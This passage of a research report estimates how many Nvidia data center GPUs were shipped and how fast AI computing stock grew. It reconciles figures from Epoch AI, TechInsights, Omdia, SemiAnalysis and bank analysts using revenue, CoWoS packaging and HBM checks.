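For computing power, the growth rates of the total stock and of annual additions are closer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, while the amount added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. When growth in sales slows, growth in the stock takes longer to slow because the existing total is still small compared with new sales. Growth in the stock has since slowed too, as *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) found that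 total computing power rose 2.6× in a year. The 4.6× in the title measures how much work the chips can do when running AI agents, which depends on more than 8-bit operations.

Companies worldwide had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, including about 13.6 million from Nvidia's chips since 2022. Epoch estimates that 16 million of the 20 million were running by then if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two.

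Epoch AI estimated earlier that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips alone had grown 2.3× a year since 2019. That rate is lower partly because it includes the years before the AI boom. Hopper still provided 77% of the total at the time of the estimate.

### Shipments in 2026

Epoch's spending data stop at the end of 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters were incomplete. For 2026, this report makes a rough calculation from Nvidia's revenue rather than using a published count. It assumes that 97% of compute revenue came from hardware and that Nvidia received $43,200 per GPU, the middle of Epoch's price range for the GB300.

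| Period in 2026 | Compute revenue ($bn) | GPUs (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1–25 | 14.0 | 0.31 |
| January 26 – April 26 | 60.4 | 1.36 |
| April 27 – July 26 | 71.5 | 1.61 |
| July 27 – October 25 | 86.1 | 1.93 |
| October 26 – December 31 | 63.4 | 1.42 |
| Total | 295.4 | 6.6 |

The January figure is a proportional share of the quarter that ended on January 25. The figure for the quarter to October is 80% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue, since 80% was compute's share in the previous two quarters. The last row assumes that sales continue at the same daily rate until the end of December.

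By this calculation, Nvidia will ship about 6.6 million flagship GPUs in 2026, roughly 50% more than in 2025. The estimate ranges from 5.8 to 7.5 million across Epoch's full price range for the GB300. If all 6.6 million were Blackwells, they would provide about 17 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice the 2025 total.

The true number could fall outside that range. The last row may be too low because Nvidia's sales have been rising and the GB200s still in the mix cost less than the GB300. Epoch's Blackwell prices may also be too high, which would make the GPU count too low. But every $10 billion of CPUs that Nvidia sells without GPUs would reduce the total by about 230,000 GPUs.

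Chips for China barely affect the result. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to October assumed no data center compute revenue from China.

Rubin, which began shipping in August, adds more uncertainty. According to Epoch, Nvidia had recognised no Rubin revenue by the end of July, so Rubin can affect only the last two rows of the table. If Nvidia charges more for a Rubin GPU than for a GB300, the same revenue would mean fewer GPUs and a lower total for 2026.

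## Why do published figures disagree?

Published shipment figures differ mainly because they count different chips. The largest gap is for 2023. The research firm TechInsights estimated that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data center GPUs that year, according to Data Center Dynamics. That is nearly three times Epoch's count of 1.29 million, which covers only flagship GPUs.

TechInsights also estimated Nvidia's revenue from these GPUs, which Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA's GPU shipment volume last year was exposed* (2024) lists for both 2022 and 2023. Dividing revenue by units gives an average price:

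| Year | Revenue ($bn) | GPUs (millions) | Average price | Average flagship price, from Epoch's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10.9 | 2.64 | $4,100 | $13,100 |
| 2023 | 36.2 | 3.76 | $9,600 | $26,500 |

An H100 sold for around $30,000 in 2023, so most of the GPUs in TechInsights' count must be much cheaper cards.

TechInsights and Epoch may roughly agree on how many flagships Nvidia shipped in 2023. If the cheaper cards sold for $2,500 on average, TechInsights' 2023 figures would imply about 1.1 million flagships and 2.6 million cheaper cards. The same calculation for 2022 gives about 0.4 million flagships, half of Epoch's count. The $2,500 price is a guess. At $1,500, the results would be 1.2 million flagships in 2023 and 0.6 million in 2022. At either price, Epoch's count looks more likely to be too high for 2022 than for 2023, because Epoch treats revenue from cheaper cards as if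 it came from flagships, and those cards were a larger part of Nvidia's business before the H100.

### How many cheaper cards?

The Next Platform, a news site about data center hardware, estimated shipments for fiscal 2023 (roughly 2022) from Nvidia's revenue. It subtracted $4.5 billion for networking from $15.0 billion of data center revenue. It assumed that 40% of the remaining $10.5 billion came from cards that plug into a standard server slot, at about $5,000 each, which gives 840,000 cards. It attributed the other 60% to servers and multi-GPU boards containing about 356,000 GPUs.

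The Next Platform's total is 1.2 million GPUs, less than half of TechInsights' 2.64 million, even though both counts include cheaper cards and use similar revenue. The entire difference could come from The Next Platform's assumed price of $5,000 per plug-in card. With an average price of $1,800, its method would also have given about 2.64 million. Counts of all data center GPUs are therefore very sensitive to the price assumed for the cheapest ones.

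Wells Fargo analyst Aaron Rakers built a model that covers every GPU sold for data centers, including AMD's and Intel's, whether customers use it for AI, video encoding or virtual reality. The Next Platform used his totals to estimate how many of Nvidia's GPUs were the more powerful kind with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked and placed beside the GPU die. TSMC joins the memory and the die into one package with a process called CoWoS. Cheaper cards use ordinary graphics memory and don't need CoWoS.

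The Next Platform made a "wild guess" that GPUs with CoWoS and HBM would rise from about a quarter of Nvidia's units in 2022 to about a third in 2027. This fits the other evidence. A quarter to a third of TechInsights' 2023 total is 0.94 to 1.25 million GPUs, slightly below Epoch's flagship count.

Some press reports of the TechInsights study also contain a tenfold error. TechInsights counted 3.85 million data center GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel in 2023, of which AMD and Intel together accounted for 90,000. Wallstreetcn gives AMD about 500,000 and Intel 400,000, but the correct figures are almost certainly 50,000 and 40,000. TweakTown's *NVIDIA reportedly has 98% of the AI GPU market* gives AMD and Intel 710,000 together.

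TechInsights' *Data-Center AI Chip Market* (2024) valued the 2023 market at $17.7 billion and gave Nvidia 65% of it, or $11.5 billion. Nvidia reported $38.9 billion of compute revenue for the matching fiscal year, so the market TechInsights measured cannot include all of Nvidia's data center GPUs.

### Counting what buyers bought

Omdia, another research firm, estimates how many GPUs particular companies buy. It works from their capital spending, server shipments and information from the supply chain. Data Center Dynamics reported its estimates of Hopper purchases in 2024:

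| Buyer | Hopper GPUs |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 |
| ByteDance | about 230,000 |
| Tencent | about 230,000 |
| Meta | 224,000 |
| xAI and Tesla | about 200,000 |
| Amazon | 196,000 |
| Google | 169,000 |
| Total | about 1.73 million |

Epoch's data contain 3.63 million Hopper GPUs for 2024, including H20s, so the seven buyers on Omdia's list account for roughly half. The list was not meant to cover the whole market. It leaves out Oracle, for example, which bought 125,000 by Omdia's estimate, according to Epoch AI.

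Omdia's counts may also be too low for the companies on the list. Its figures for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle add up to 975,000, or 36% of the H100s and H200s in Epoch's data. Nvidia said cloud providers brought in about 45% of data center revenue in the quarter to July 2024, and Epoch assumes it meant these four. If 975,000 were 45% of the total, Nvidia would have sold only 2.2 million H100s and H200s in 2024. Epoch's estimate of Hopper revenue would then imply an average price of about $35,000, compared with the $25,000 implied by Huang's figures.

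Meta's plans support the same conclusion. In January 2024, Meta said it would buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year, about 50% more than Omdia's estimate, but it never confirmed that it bought that many. Confino (2024) reports in *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* that Nvidia declined to comment on Omdia's report.

Epoch uses Omdia's figures only to estimate how purchases divide between companies. When scaled to the same total share of Nvidia's revenue as Bloomberg's estimates, with an allowance for Oracle, Omdia's figures put Microsoft at 18% of that revenue and Meta at 8.4%, close to Bloomberg's 19% and 9.3%. Omdia's proportions therefore seem more reliable than its unit counts.

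An earlier Omdia estimate seems too high. PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion* reported Omdia's estimate that Nvidia sold 500,000 H100s in the quarter ending October 2023. Epoch estimates 260,000 for the third calendar quarter and 422,000 for the fourth. PC Gamer considered Omdia's number consistent with Nvidia's $14.5 billion of data center revenue, because 500,000 H100s would cost $10 to 20 billion at $20,000 to $40,000 each, but that price range is too wide to test the estimate well. At $30,700 each, the middle of Epoch's price range for 2023, the H100s alone would have cost $15.4 billion, more than all of Nvidia's data center revenue that quarter.

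Loose figures like this also appear in research papers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites a report that Nvidia shipped 500,000 A100s in the third quarter of 2023. That number is probably Omdia's estimate for the H100, misattributed to the A100. Epoch's figure for A100s that quarter is 55,000.

The same paper estimates that Nvidia had made 4.5 million H100s by the end of 2024. It starts from a press estimate of up to 1.5 million in the last quarter of that year and assumes an average of about 1 million per quarter. But Nvidia's own count as of October 2025, ten months later, was only 4 million Hopper GPUs, excluding China.

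### What SemiAnalysis makes public

SemiAnalysis combines evidence from suppliers and buyers. In *Nvidia's Ramp*, Patel and colleagues list four inputs to their forecast:

- the supply of CoWoS packaging and HBM
- demand and spending plans among cloud companies, startups and other businesses
- property and power for new data centers
- information from server makers

The resulting forecasts of units, prices and revenue are behind a paywall, so the public can see what kinds of evidence the model uses but not how much weight each gets. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, July 2023) includes one free unit figure, a forecast that Nvidia would increase H100 shipments to more than 400,000 a quarter. In Epoch's data, Nvidia passed that level in the last quarter of 2023.

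SemiAnalysis also explains why estimates based on production can exceed those based on revenue. In one example, which deliberately assumes a slow timeline, Nvidia records revenue for an H100 four to five months after TSMC starts making it. In 2023 Nvidia also ordered many GPU dies before TSMC had the capacity to package them, so TSMC stored them. While production is growing, a count of dies will therefore be higher than a count of finished packages, which will be higher than a count of GPUs sold.

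### Checking the counts against packaging and memory

Because every flagship GPU needs CoWoS and cheaper cards do not, the amount of CoWoS packaging Nvidia uses is a useful check on flagship counts. TSMC packages many GPUs together on one round silicon wafer and then cuts them apart. Epoch AI calculates the number of wafers as:

> CoWoS wafers = units ÷ (packages per wafer × yield)

Epoch estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024. That figure corresponds to the GPUs packaged that year rather than the GPUs sold. To estimate the number packaged, Epoch assumes that packaging happens about eight weeks before sale, so it assigns two-thirds of each quarter's sales to the previous quarter. It also adds chips that Nvidia made but did not sell.

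| GPUs packaged in 2024 | Thousands |
|---|---|
| One-third of sales in the first quarter of 2024 | 230 |
| All sales in the other three quarters of 2024 | 3,146 |
| Two-thirds of sales in the first quarter of 2025 | 808 |
| Unsold H20s and H200s packaged in 2024 | about 430 |
| Total | about 4,610 |

Dividing 4.61 million GPUs by 187,000 wafers gives about 24.7 working GPUs per wafer. Epoch puts the yield for Hopper packages at 95 to 99%. At 97%, each wafer would hold an average of 25.4 packages, and the formula becomes:

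> 4.61 million ÷ (25.4 × 0.97) ≈ 187,000 wafers

That average is physically plausible. An H100's die and six memory stacks cover about 1,540 square millimetres, so a 300 mm wafer has room for at most 46 packages, and fewer in practice because of gaps and wasted space at the edge. The limit is about 27 for a B200, which has two dies and eight memory stacks. Most of the GPUs packaged in 2024 were Hopper models, such as the H100.

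The calculation only tests whether Epoch AI's estimates are consistent with each other, because it takes the number of GPUs from Epoch's revenue-based sales data. JP Morgan's estimate is better evidence. The bank estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 wafers in 2024, only 3% more than Epoch's estimate, but it does not publish its method and may also have used Nvidia's revenue.

Epoch estimates that Nvidia used 53% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2024 and 59% in 2025. These shares are less certain than the wafer counts because TSMC does not publish its capacity. Epoch instead draws a straight line between analysts' year-end estimates. The midpoints of those estimates imply a capacity of roughly 310,000 to 325,000 wafers in 2024, which would make Nvidia's share that year 58 to 60%.

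A rough check against TSMC's packaging capacity shows that the 3.76 million GPUs TechInsights estimated for 2023 could not all have been flagships. By the end of that year, TSMC could package at most about 16,000 wafers a month. If it had kept up that rate all year and given Nvidia 53% of the wafers, Nvidia would have had enough for about 2.5 million GPUs, assuming the 2024 average number of GPUs per wafer.

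The check is weaker for Blackwell. Nvidia's use of CoWoS wafers doubled to 377,000 in 2025, while its GPU sales rose only 16%, largely because Blackwell packages are bigger. Blackwell also uses a newer version of the process, CoWoS-L, whose yield is harder to estimate. In an earlier study of the B200's production cost, Epoch AI put the yield between 65% and 95%. At 95%, the same wafers would produce 46% more working GPUs than at 65%.

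Memory purchases provide a second check on GPU estimates. Epoch multiplies the number of GPUs by the memory in each one and the price per gigabyte, then divides by the packaging yield to account for memory lost in failed packages. By this method, Epoch estimates that Nvidia bought about $24.3 billion of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, or 69% of the world's supply by value. TrendForce, a market research firm, estimated 68%. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled that year, partly because a B300 has 288 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB in an H100.

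### GPUs made but not sold

Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia probably intended to sell them in China once the US allowed it. Its later H200 sales there were under $0.9 billion through July 2026, or only about 35,000 GPUs at Epoch's 2025 price.

Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of H20s after the April 2025 export ban. Companies value unsold stock at what it cost to make, so Epoch divided this amount by the production cost of an H20 and estimated that the write-down covered 600,000 to 700,000 GPUs. Independent reports gave the same range.

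Epoch assumes Nvidia finished all of these H200s and about 90% of the H20s during 2025. Adding these roughly 1.3 million GPUs to the 4.46 million sold would raise the year's total by almost 30%.

Production forecasts for the first Blackwell GPUs were also higher than sales estimates. Wccftech reported that Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to make 250,000 to 300,000 in the last quarter of 2024 and 750,000 to 800,000 in the first quarter of 2025. Epoch estimates sales of 201,000 and 521,000 in those quarters. Part of the difference comes from the delay between making a GPU and selling it, but Morgan Stanley's forecast may also have been too high.

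Forecasts for 2026 also count production. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast of 5.4 million Nvidia chips, including 2.4 million Rubins, from 595,000 CoWoS wafers. UBS forecast 7.4 million GPUs, according to Wccftech. Nvidia's revenue suggests sales of about 6.6 million, between the two forecasts.

Even the number of wafers is uncertain. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a report in the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes that Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for 2026, about 40% more than Morgan Stanley expected.

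### The figures side by side

| Source | What it counts | Period | Evidence | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechInsights | All Nvidia data center GPUs | 2022 | Market research | 2.64 million |
| TechInsights | All Nvidia data center GPUs | 2023 | Market research | 3.76 million |
| The Next Platform | All Nvidia data center GPUs | Fiscal 2023 (roughly 2022) | Revenue and assumed prices | 1.2 million |
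| Wells Fargo, with The Next Platform's split | Share of Nvidia data center GPUs with CoWoS and HBM | 2022 to 2027 | Analyst model and a guess | From about 1/4 to 1/3 |
| Omdia | H100s sold | Quarter to October 2023 | Market research | 500,000 |
| Omdia | Hopper GPUs bought by the seven listed buyers | 2024 | Capital spending, server shipments, supply chain | 1.73 million |
| SemiAnalysis | H100s shipped per quarter | Forecast from July 2023 | Supply chain and demand | More than 400,000 |
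| Epoch AI | Flagship GPUs sold | 2023 | Revenue and prices | 1.29 million |
| Epoch AI | Flagship GPUs sold | 2024 | Revenue and prices | 3.84 million |
| Calculated from Epoch AI | Flagship GPUs packaged | 2024 | Sales, unsold stock and packaging time | 4.6 million |
| Nvidia | Hopper GPUs shipped outside China | Through October 2025 | Company disclosure | 4 million |
| Nvidia | Blackwell packages shipped outside China | Through October 2025 | Company disclosure | 3 million |
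| Morgan Stanley | Nvidia chips shipped | Forecast for 2026 | CoWoS wafers | 5.4 million |
| UBS | Nvidia GPUs made | Forecast for 2026 | CoWoS demand | 7.4 million |
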